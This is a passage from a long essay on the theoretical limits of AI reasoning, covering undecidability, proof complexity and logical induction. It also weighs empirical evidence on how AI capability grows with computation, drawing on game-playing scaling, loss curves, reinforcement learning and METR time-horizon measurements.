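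However, the data an AI needs may already exist. In Yudkowsky's story, people eventually read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. A commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* points out that a real AI could start with tens of thousands of years of online video and audio, and hundreds of terabytes of text. AlphaFold's developers relied on protein structures that laboratories had already determined.

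Simulation can also turn computation into data. Another commenter cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess and reached a superhuman level within hours by playing against itself. The post's author replies that playing millions of games is a lot of processing. That's true, but it took far less time than the centuries people had spent studying chess. This approach requires rules that are known and take little computation to simulate, and it can't reveal laws that the programmers left out. For example, titotal illustrated the apple post with computer-generated pictures of an apple and grass, made with software that didn't include Newton's law of gravity.

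A better reasoner can also choose better experiments. Suppose a material melts at one of a million possible temperatures. Finding it by testing temperatures at random could take about a million tests. An AI that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only 20, but it has to wait for each result before choosing the next test. If it can run 999 tests at once, it can finish in two rounds by spreading each round's tests evenly over the remaining range.

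## Whether a general reasoner could become logically omniscient

Pure mathematics needs no experiments, so a fast enough mind might seem able to work out every theorem that follows from the usual axioms. Philosophers call a mind logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An AI that came close to this would know the answer to nearly every question that its existing knowledge settles, possibly including questions about how to build a better AI.

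### An unwanted result in the logic of knowledge

In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. In its standard version, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible situation that fits their information. This implies that a person who knows P also knows everything that follows from P, because whatever follows from P is true in all the situations where P is. As Aaronson points out, a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, but on this account anyone who knew the rules would also know the answer. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

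The philosopher Robert Stalnaker noticed that logically omniscient people could never learn anything by thinking over facts they already had. Treating a person's knowledge as a list of the true sentences they accept avoids this problem, but doesn't explain how people answer new questions. Most people can immediately say that 83,190 isn't prime, for example, even if they have never considered it before. The wording of a question also matters. Many people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, because it equals 40² − 3², but the same people may be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer is the same fact.

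Aaronson suggests treating knowledge as having a fast method for answering an infinite family of questions. People know a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring, so on this view they know the product of 37 and 43 but not the prime factors of 1,591, even though both questions describe the same equation.

A reasoner can know every method it can build from the ones it already knows without being logically omniscient. Rules that Alan Cobham proposed in 1965 show how. They start with simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and let a reasoner apply one known method to the output of another. They also allow repetition, but only about as many times as some available number has digits, and only if the numbers don't get longer along the way. These rules produce exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. If factoring has no polynomial-time method,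 a reasoner could know every method the rules produce and still be unable to factor large numbers quickly.

Aaronson acknowledges gaps in the proposal. One is that the same question belongs to many families, some harder than others. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is prime, but anyone can tell that 432,150 isn't, because it ends in 0. Another is that a task of fixed size counts as easy in a theory about how difficulty grows with the input. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard is easy in this sense, even though it might take about $10^{60}$ steps, far too many to carry out. He doesn't think complexity theory has solved Hintikka's problem, but it does explain how a mind could reason without mistakes and still not know something that follows from what it knows.

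### Knowing, answering and proving

People may mean different things by an all-knowing AI. In the strict sense, an omniscient AI already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No finite machine could store all of these consequences separately, because there are infinitely many true sums alone (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on).

Answering any question on request is a more sensible goal. A pocket calculator stores almost no multiplication results, but it can compute any product that fits on its screen. A reasoner that could do the same for every question would need a method that always finishes with the right answer, and to be practical, the method would have to finish quickly.

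A reasoner could also prove things that no human has managed to prove while failing on many other questions, and it wouldn't need a general method to do so. The theorems below mostly concern the ability to answer every question, so they don't rule out a reasoner that proves more than humans can.

### The limits on answering every question

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no method can decide every question in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Turing's argument starts by supposing that a program H could always correctly predict whether any given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

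Suppose a reasoner could always tell whether a statement follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. For any program, the claim that it stops can be written as a statement of arithmetic. If the program does stop, a record of the run can be turned into a proof of that statement. If it never stops, the statement is false, and the axioms can't prove it because they are true. The reasoner could therefore decide whether any program stops, as H was supposed to, which is impossible. The argument needs only a short list of axioms, so they can be included in the statement as a premise, as in "if these axioms hold, then this program stops". First-order logic is therefore undecidable even without any axioms.

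This limit still allows a computer to find every theorem eventually, by going through all possible proofs in order of length. But in general, it can't tell whether a statement it hasn't proved yet has a proof. An immortal reasoner could therefore come to know each consequence at some point, but it would never know them all at the same time.

Propositional logic, the logic of satisfiability formulas, is much simpler, because a reasoner can always check whether a formula is true in every case by trying every combination of true and false. But this problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers are quick to check. A single combination that makes the formula false is enough to show that the answer is "no", but there may be no short proof that the answer is "yes". Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, note that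 if NP and coNP are different, as most theorists believe, then in every conventional proof system infinitely many theorems of propositional logic have only infeasibly long proofs.

A reasoner might settle for knowing only the statements that have reasonably short proofs. But deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). Aaronson notes that for $n = 1{,}000$, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check all $2^{1000}$ possible proofs.

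Short theorems don't always have short proofs. Suppose a computer could evaluate a formula that gave a maximum length for the shortest proof of any theorem with $n$ symbols. A reasoner could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by trying every proof up to that length and, if none worked, concluding that it isn't. Church and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every statement, so no formula that a computer can evaluate gives such a maximum, however fast the formula grows.

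Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that even a very limited part of mathematics has this problem. Presburger arithmetic covers statements about whole numbers that use addition and order but not multiplication. A method exists that decides all of them, but any such method needs more than

$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps for some statements of length $n$, once $n$ is large enough, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. If $c$ were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take $2^{1024}$ steps, or about $10^{308}$. The shortest proofs can be that long too.

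| Question | Difficulty in general | Unproved assumption needed to call it intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Does this follow from the axioms of arithmetic? | No method always answers | None |
| Is this true in Presburger arithmetic? | More than $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps | None |
| Is this propositional formula true in every case? | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Does this have a proof of at most $n$ symbols? | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |

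A reasoner can sometimes avoid a long proof. Dean and Naibo mention specially constructed statements whose proofs are astronomically long, although there is a short proof that a proof exists. A reasoner who accepts stronger axioms can then conclude that such a statement is true without seeing the long proof. These examples are contrived, but they show that proof length depends on the axioms or concepts a reasoner starts with, so choosing better ones can help more than extra speed.

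### Gödel's letter

In 1956, fifteen years before anyone defined NP-completeness, Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of $n$ symbols. If the time grew only like $Kn$ or $Kn^2$, for some constant $K$, he thought this would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", because a machine could then replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. The mathematician could choose an $n$ so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about the problem.

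If $K$ is 1,000 and the machine takes 100 billion steps a second, a search of $Kn^2$ steps through all proofs of up to a million symbols would take less than three hours. The machine could then run the same search on the statement's negation. Anyone with this machine could learn within a week which conjectures on a list of famous ones had proofs or refutations of that length.

Gödel's condition is much stronger than P = NP, which allows any fixed power of $n$. If the search took $n^{10}$ steps, finding a million-symbol proof would take $10^{60}$ steps, and the machine would be useless for this purpose. A constant factor as large as $10^{50}$ would also make it useless.

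Even the fast machine wouldn't be omniscient. It would miss theorems whose shortest proofs are longer than its limit, and undecidability guarantees that there are always more of these. Gödel also showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. His letter excludes choosing the axioms from the machine's work. The machine also wouldn't decide which statements are worth asking about, though it could presumably help people try out definitions.

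### Estimating what one can't yet prove

A reasoner that can't prove a statement might still estimate how likely it is to be true. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes logical omniscience. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This fact follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as any mathematical truth does, and the rules of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner that follows these rules must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

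*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing these rules with a criterion based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders can follow any strategy that a polynomial-time program can produce. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

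Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share every day, and once the proof appears, each share pays a dollar. The trader then makes 50 cents a day forever, so a reasoner that meets the criterion has to raise the price. Prices also can't keep swinging between 40 and 60 cents, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high. So every price must converge.

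Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the final prices are fully consistent. Every theorem ends up at $1, every refutable statement at $0, and every statement the axioms don't settle in between. Some of the learning happens much earlier. If an efficient program can generate a list of theorems, the reasoner promptly learns to give them high prices, however hard they are to prove. In a shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe this as outpacing the process that proves the theorems. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the reasoner learns to price "the $n$th digit is a 7" at about 10 cents for large $n$.

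The final prices would be a kind of omniscience, but the reasoner never reaches a day when all of them have settled. We also can't calculate in general how long a price takes to settle. If we could, we could search for a proof of a statement while tracking its price more and more precisely. Eventually we would either find a proof or see that the final price is below $1, which means that no proof exists. This would decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do, however fast it is.

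The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is also extremely slow. Each day it combines a growing number of trading strategies into one trader, giving far less weight to strategies later on its list. It then searches by brute force for prices at which this trader gains almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. If the day's trades involve 100 statements and the algorithm tries only prices in whole cents, there are about $10^{200}$ possible lists of prices. It may have to test each list against $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of true and false.

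It may also learn slowly. The proof limits each strategy's total winnings, but the limit doubles with each place down the list. If the hundredth strategy can lose at most a dollar, it could win up to about $8 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. If it wins a dollar a day by exploiting a pattern the prices don't reflect, this could go on for more than $10^{30}$ days without exceeding the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm doesn't choose what to think about, which any practical reasoner must do. Their criterion describes well what sensible beliefs about unproved mathematics would look like, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to acquire such beliefs quickly.

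### The Lighthill-Rabin argument

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. When this didn't happen, the British mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 blamed what he called the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program has to consider. In 1974 Rabin gave the argument a firmer basis with the result on Presburger arithmetic. He suspected that even short statements would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impossible to settle in practice.

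Dean and Naibo have updated the argument, which now goes roughly like this:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding provability in general accurately measures how difficult this is.
2. Deciding provability has very high complexity.
3. No computer that people can build and use can decide arbitrary instances of a problem that complex.

They conclude that AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs, but say computers may still help a great deal with calculating, checking proofs and suggesting conjectures.

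Three successes might seem to count against this. In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, which had been open since the 1930s. The problem asks whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The program needed eight days and more than 2.6 million attempts to rewrite equations, but the proof it found has only 13 lines.

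The second success, from 2016, concerns triples of whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. A satisfiability solver showed that the numbers from 1 to $n$ can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour if $n$ is at most 7,824, but not if $n$ is larger. The solver used about four years of processor time, and its proof takes up 200 terabytes.

The third used a language model and can be explained with the card game SET. Each card has several features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the problem is to find the largest collection that contains no set. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write programs that choose cards, kept the best programs, and had the model improve them. After about 2.5 million rounds,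 it had found a collection of 512 cards with no set, 16 more than the previous record.

Dean and Naibo regard all three as refined forms of brute force. They also point out that each result is a claim that some object exists, such as a proof or a collection of cards, which a computer can confirm by finding one. Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A search could refute it by finding an exception, but no number of successful cases would prove it. Many famous open questions have this form or a more complicated one, so Dean and Naibo expected AI's influence to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

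However, if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof, a computer could find it. Dean and Naibo accept this, but reply that long-standing problems have usually required new concepts or ideas from distant fields, and that the automated provers of the time had difficulty finding even suitable uses of mathematical induction. The description of those provers is fair, but it concerns particular programs and doesn't follow from the complexity of provability.

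### The argument after the proofs of autumn 2026

When they wrote, Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question whose resolution could reasonably be credited to computing technology. They thought such a resolution, if it ever came, might be a long way off. About two years later, AI systems produced the reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the reported proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

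Neither result fits the pattern of the three earlier successes. An algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis only if it is correct and fast enough on every formula, which testing cannot establish. VP ≠ VNP is the claim that no sufficiently short calculation produces the permanent, so finding one example doesn't prove it. Dean and Naibo list P ≠ NP among the famous questions that seem to have an especially complicated logical form, and VP ≠ VNP is its algebraic counterpart. In 2011 Aaronson had mentioned designing faster algorithms, "ironically", as something that people might still do better than computers.

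Proof-checking software has accepted a version of each result, but the latest reports mention no completed review by human experts. The software can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, which is usually much less work than finding the proof.

If the results hold up, Dean and Naibo's conclusion looks wrong for at least some of the questions that mathematicians care about. The theorems behind their second and third premises are unaffected, but their first premise is weak. The complexity of deciding provability is a mathematical fact and didn't change between 2024 and 2026, while the ability of computers to settle open questions apparently changed a great deal. That complexity therefore can't accurately measure the difficulty that AI might reduce.

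Dean and Naibo acknowledged this weakness, writing that the questions mathematicians naturally ask might be easier than arbitrary ones. They called this objection one of considerable importance. Nobody has a good theory of which questions these are. Mathematicians choose problems that seem connected to what they already understand, which may favour statements with proofs of manageable length. It may also favour statements whose proofs resemble existing ones, which would suit a system that has learned from the mathematical literature.

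They could call the new systems brute force on a larger scale, because these systems still generate candidates and test them. They already use the term for FunSearch, which tried a few million programs to search a space of about $10^{1975}$ possible collections of cards. But used that broadly, "brute force" also describes a mathematician who tries one idea after another and drops those that fail, so the term gives no reason to expect slow progress.

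The new results don't show that AI systems can solve most open problems. Companies tend to announce successes, and we can infer little from a few proofs about how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve. Fixing a list of open problems and a budget for each in advance, then publishing the failures as well, would be more informative. Even that would test only questions that people have thought to ask, and Rabin could still be right about nearly all the others.

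### Superhuman without omniscience

Chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming omniscient about chess. The rules fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but no person or program knows the answer. Similarly, an AI could prove more theorems than all human mathematicians together and still be unable to settle most statements of a few hundred symbols.

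The impossibility of omniscience is therefore an argument against scenarios in which an AI works out everything in advance, but not against rapid progress in mathematics or AI research. For example, an AI designing its successor might want to know whether the new system will ever take some forbidden action. No method can answer this for every possible program, because one could write a program that takes the action exactly when some other program stops, and no method can always tell whether a program will stop. The AI could still choose a design simple enough to analyse, or prove a weaker guarantee. Otherwise it would have to run the system and observe it, which takes time and doesn't reveal what the system will do later.

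## How capability has risen with computation

Chess programs overtook the best human players partly because computers got faster, so their ratings give some idea of how much extra computation improves play. Researchers have since made more careful measurements on other games and on language models. Any argument that hardness will slow AI down has to be consistent with these results, although complexity theory didn't predict any of them.

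### Board games

In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), Felten estimates that the best chess programs have historically improved by about 50 Elo points a year. Computing power doubled roughly every 18 months over the same decades, so the programs gained about 75 points per doubling. A program with a 75-point advantage scores about 61% against the older version. Faster hardware accounts for only part of this gain, because programmers were also improving the software.

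Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this complication by using the same learning method, AlphaZero, throughout. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A doubling therefore adds about 150 points, which Jones equates to winning about two games in three against the weaker network.

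Jones compares this with a simpler contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two times in three. Playing Hex might similarly mean picking the best strategy from a pool whose size is proportional to computation, though Jones accepts that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Hex also has a true problem size, the number of rows. Perfect play on boards of any size is NP-hard, and the measured computation needed for it grew exponentially, by a factor of about seven for each additional row and column. On the 9 × 9 board, training took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days and a 19 × 19 board about 97,000 years. Even if a developer's computation grew fourfold every year, the developer could add a row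 and column only every 17 months.

Computers passed the human level on large Hex boards in 2020, according to Jones, even though perfect play requires an exponential amount of computation. They didn't need to play perfectly to beat people, who don't play perfectly either.

A program can also use more computation during the game, by looking at more possible continuations before it moves. Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much of this search to play equally well. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rose in proportion to the logarithm of computation.

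### Many attempts and one checker

A language model can search by attempting the same problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 give 99%. Real problems vary more than this formula assumes. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open language model try to fix real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, the model fixed 15.9% of them, and with 250 it produced at least one correct fix for 56%. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 30 attempts per bug would have been enough to fix over 99% of them. So the model could fix some bugs easily but had almost no chance of fixing others, even with many attempts.

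Someone still has to pick out the correct answer from the attempts. Software tests or a proof checker can do this, but their reliability limits how reliable the result can be. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts all correct answers but also 1% of wrong ones. Then only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct, and more attempts don't raise that share. If the checker accepts only one in a million wrong answers, 99.9% of the accepted answers are correct. Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic checker, voting among the answers stopped helping after a few hundred attempts.

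Solutions to problems in NP can, by definition, be checked quickly and without error, so repeated sampling suits these problems well. But it is still a kind of brute force. Making a thousand times as many attempts makes up for a chance of success that is a thousand times lower, which is about the drop caused by having to guess ten more coin flips correctly. Training can help far more if it raises each attempt's chance of success.

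### The loss curve

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss. Suppose it follows a power law in training computation $C$ with an exponent of 0.05:

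$$L(C) - L_\infty = kC^{-0.05}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the unavoidable part and $k$ is a constant. Halving the left side requires doubling $C^{0.05}$, which means multiplying $C$ by $2^{20}$, or about a million.

The exponent comes from graphs that OpenAI published in 2020. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord points out that the total loss on one of them falls only from 6 to 3 while computation rises a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This growth is polynomial, but Ord notes that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable when the power is so high.

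However, the exponent depends heavily on the assumed floor. OpenAI's formula had no floor, so the 0.05 describes the total loss. In 2022 DeepMind fitted a curve with a floor of about 1.69 to its Chinchilla experiments, and the fitted exponents imply that the loss above the floor falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$. On that estimate, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the computation, rather than a million times. The two studies also trained their models differently, so the floor doesn't explain all of the difference.

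Loss is also a logarithm. A model with a loss of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^6$, or about 400, equally likely tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to about 20 tokens. The same millionfold increase that halves the loss therefore divides this number by 20.

Small reductions in loss have accompanied large, noticeable improvements in capability. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If loss falls with computation with an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase lowers it by only 19%, yet each model was obviously more capable than the last. Ord acknowledges this and suggests that the financial value of AI may grow much faster with computation than its accuracy does.

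Cost needn't grow as fast as $C$ either. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) argues that $C$ is best understood as "logical compute", the amount of work the model does, while the practical burden also depends on how efficiently a developer can carry out that work. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that training computation was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together they amount to twelvefold annual growth in effective computation, so a millionfold increase takes about 5.6 years instead of ten. Ord argues, however, that algorithmic improvements lower the constant in the formula but don't change the steep power.

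### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Around the end of 2024, developers began to use more computation to train models by reinforcement learning on chains of thought and to let models write much longer chains before answering. Ord says in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of ordinary next-token training had stalled by then.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published graphs to compare the gains from using more computation per answer with the gains from using more in reinforcement learning. On a set of mathematics problems for strong high-school students, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computation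 for reinforcement learning.

These gains are easier to compare as odds of a correct answer. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by about four. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised it from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 16.

Ord thinks scaling up reinforcement learning was efficient only because developers started with so little of it. If it makes up 1% of training compute, ten times as much adds about 9% to the total. Once it makes up half, ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord estimates that another improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then require a million times as much reinforcement learning. By his calculation, xAI would have to replace every processor in its data centre with five data centres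 and run them on five years of the world's electricity.

Ord's figure of a million is shaky. He assumes, citing Jones, that 100 times as much ordinary training is worth about 1,000 times as much computation per answer. But Jones's ratio of 15 for each factor of ten gives 15 × 15, or 225. Since reinforcement learning needs the square of that, the estimate falls from a million to about 50,000. That is still far too much to buy soon, so Ord's conclusion holds, but the difference shows how uncertain such estimates are. Epoch AI also replies that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that developers have probably made it more efficient since those graphs. It adds that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so longer reasoning may not stay expensive.

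In February 2026 Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the steady gains came from exponentially growing inputs and couldn't continue forever. He thought that adding more processors was already becoming less effective for next-token training, and would soon become less effective for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### The index and the time horizon

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model gets a high score if it does well on tests that most other models fail. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is close to that rate. The points have no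 meaning outside the index, so it's hard to say what a model can do that one scoring 15 points lower can't.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a unit that people already understand. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve for each system that relates the probability of success $P$ to the human time $t$. In a version of the method with a common slope $\beta$ for all systems, the curve is

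$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $\alpha$ is the system's ability. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $P$ is one half, so it equals $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. It measures how hard a task the system can do, and the system itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives a series of approximate horizons, shown below with the number of doublings since the first.

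| Year | System | 50% time horizon | Doublings since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours | 9.5 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 10.5 |

The speed of this growth depends on the period measured. METR (2026) estimated in January that the doubling time was 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year, and 196 days over the whole series since 2019, or about 3.6-fold a year. Several later estimates are close to four months, or about eightfold a year.

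Training computation grew more slowly than the horizon has recently. GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and Grok 4, released 28 months later, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$. That 25-fold increase is about fourfold a year. If the horizon grows eightfold while computation grows fourfold, the horizon doubles one and a half times for each doubling of computation. Better algorithms, better data and longer reasoning also contributed to the horizon's growth.

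### When the tasks run out

METR's test has become less reliable for the most capable systems. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a system passes nearly every task, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

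Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the time horizons more than their growth rate. If every task took twice as long as METR estimated, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that grow with task length would affect the growth rate more. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

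*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the systems do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We should expect this pattern if much of the recent progress came from training and sampling with reliable checkers.

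Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI completing far shorter tasks than the charts suggest. He says the length of real OpenAI research tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. This record covers only four months at one company, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves. But METR agrees with part of the criticism. It has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

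### Felten's unit

The last column of the table of horizons rises in nearly equal steps, while the horizon itself grows exponentially. Chess ratings follow the same pattern. The table below uses Felten's figure of 50 points a year to compare a program with its version from year 0.

| Year | Elo gain | Odds against the old version | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
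| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,623 to 1 | 99.98% |

Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the odds grow exponentially, but the expected score has almost stopped rising by year 20. Whether the output is "merely linear", as Felten says, therefore depends on the unit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same point about trained game players, whose ratings rise with the logarithm of computation while their playing strength, measured by odds, follows a power law. With Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, the odds grow as $C^{1.25}$, faster than computation itself.

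Felten anticipated this objection. He calls the exponential version of the rating "ExpElo" and agrees that it makes the same predictions as Elo. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI. The US Chess Federation also divides players into 200-point classes, so people who know chess seem to regard equal differences in Elo as equal differences in skill.

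This is a reasonable test of which unit is natural, but it gives a different result for other kinds of work. Employers measured jobs in hours long before the debate about AI, and the time horizon in hours has grown exponentially. Felten's own example outside chess is the error rate of an image-recognition system, which can't keep improving linearly because it can't fall below zero.

Multiplying the working time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems without assuming a straight-line relation between ability and the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much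 easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and o1 came from crossing this range, where longer tasks were barely harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, only that each doubling represents the same amount of progress.

Felten also points out that chess ratings have a maximum, and that a program that rarely makes mistakes is already close to it. If a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves, it plays about half its games perfectly, so it should score at least 25% even against a perfect opponent. That puts it at most about 200 points below the maximum. In 2018, Felten expected chess ratings to level off within a few years, near an estimated maximum of 3,600. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses a limit of around 4,000.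 The limit, wherever it is, applies only to chess. A Hex program that plays perfectly on one board can keep improving on a larger one, and nobody has shown that AI research has a comparable maximum within reach.

One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any numerical scale for skill is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but many other tasks have a clear natural measure. This concession undermines most of his argument from chess, because his conclusion about self-improvement depended on the straight line.

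We can avoid the problem by comparing specific abilities. AI systems took about three years to progress from tasks that take people 4 minutes to tasks that take them 12 hours, and training computation grew roughly sixtyfold in that time. These figures are the same whether we plot task length in hours or in doublings.

### Growth with slower inputs

Ord notes that when linear gains require exponential resources, computer scientists usually suspect that a problem is intractable. That inference is sensible when the gain is in the size of the problem, such as the number of rows in Hex, but AI capability has no agreed measure of size. On the recent figures, computation doubles for about every seven points gained on the Capabilities Index, which looks exponential. But the same computation grows only as about the two-thirds power of the time horizon, which is slower than linear. We therefore can't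 tell from the record whether AI progress is an exponentially hard problem or a polynomial one.

The past rise in capability can rule out a strong version of the case for slow growth, in which hardness would already have kept capability rising very slowly despite the enormous growth in resources. But the pace could be very different without that growth. Going from a system with a 16-hour horizon to one that can do tasks lasting a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings. If horizons double every four months, that would take a little over two years.

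Suppose computation starts doubling every two years instead of every six months. If computation alone drives the horizon, the horizon's doubling time rises to 16 months and the seven doublings take more than nine years. If half of the doublings come from other sources that continue as before, the seven doublings take a bit under four years. Both assumptions fit the past equally well, because computation, algorithms and spending on research all grew together.

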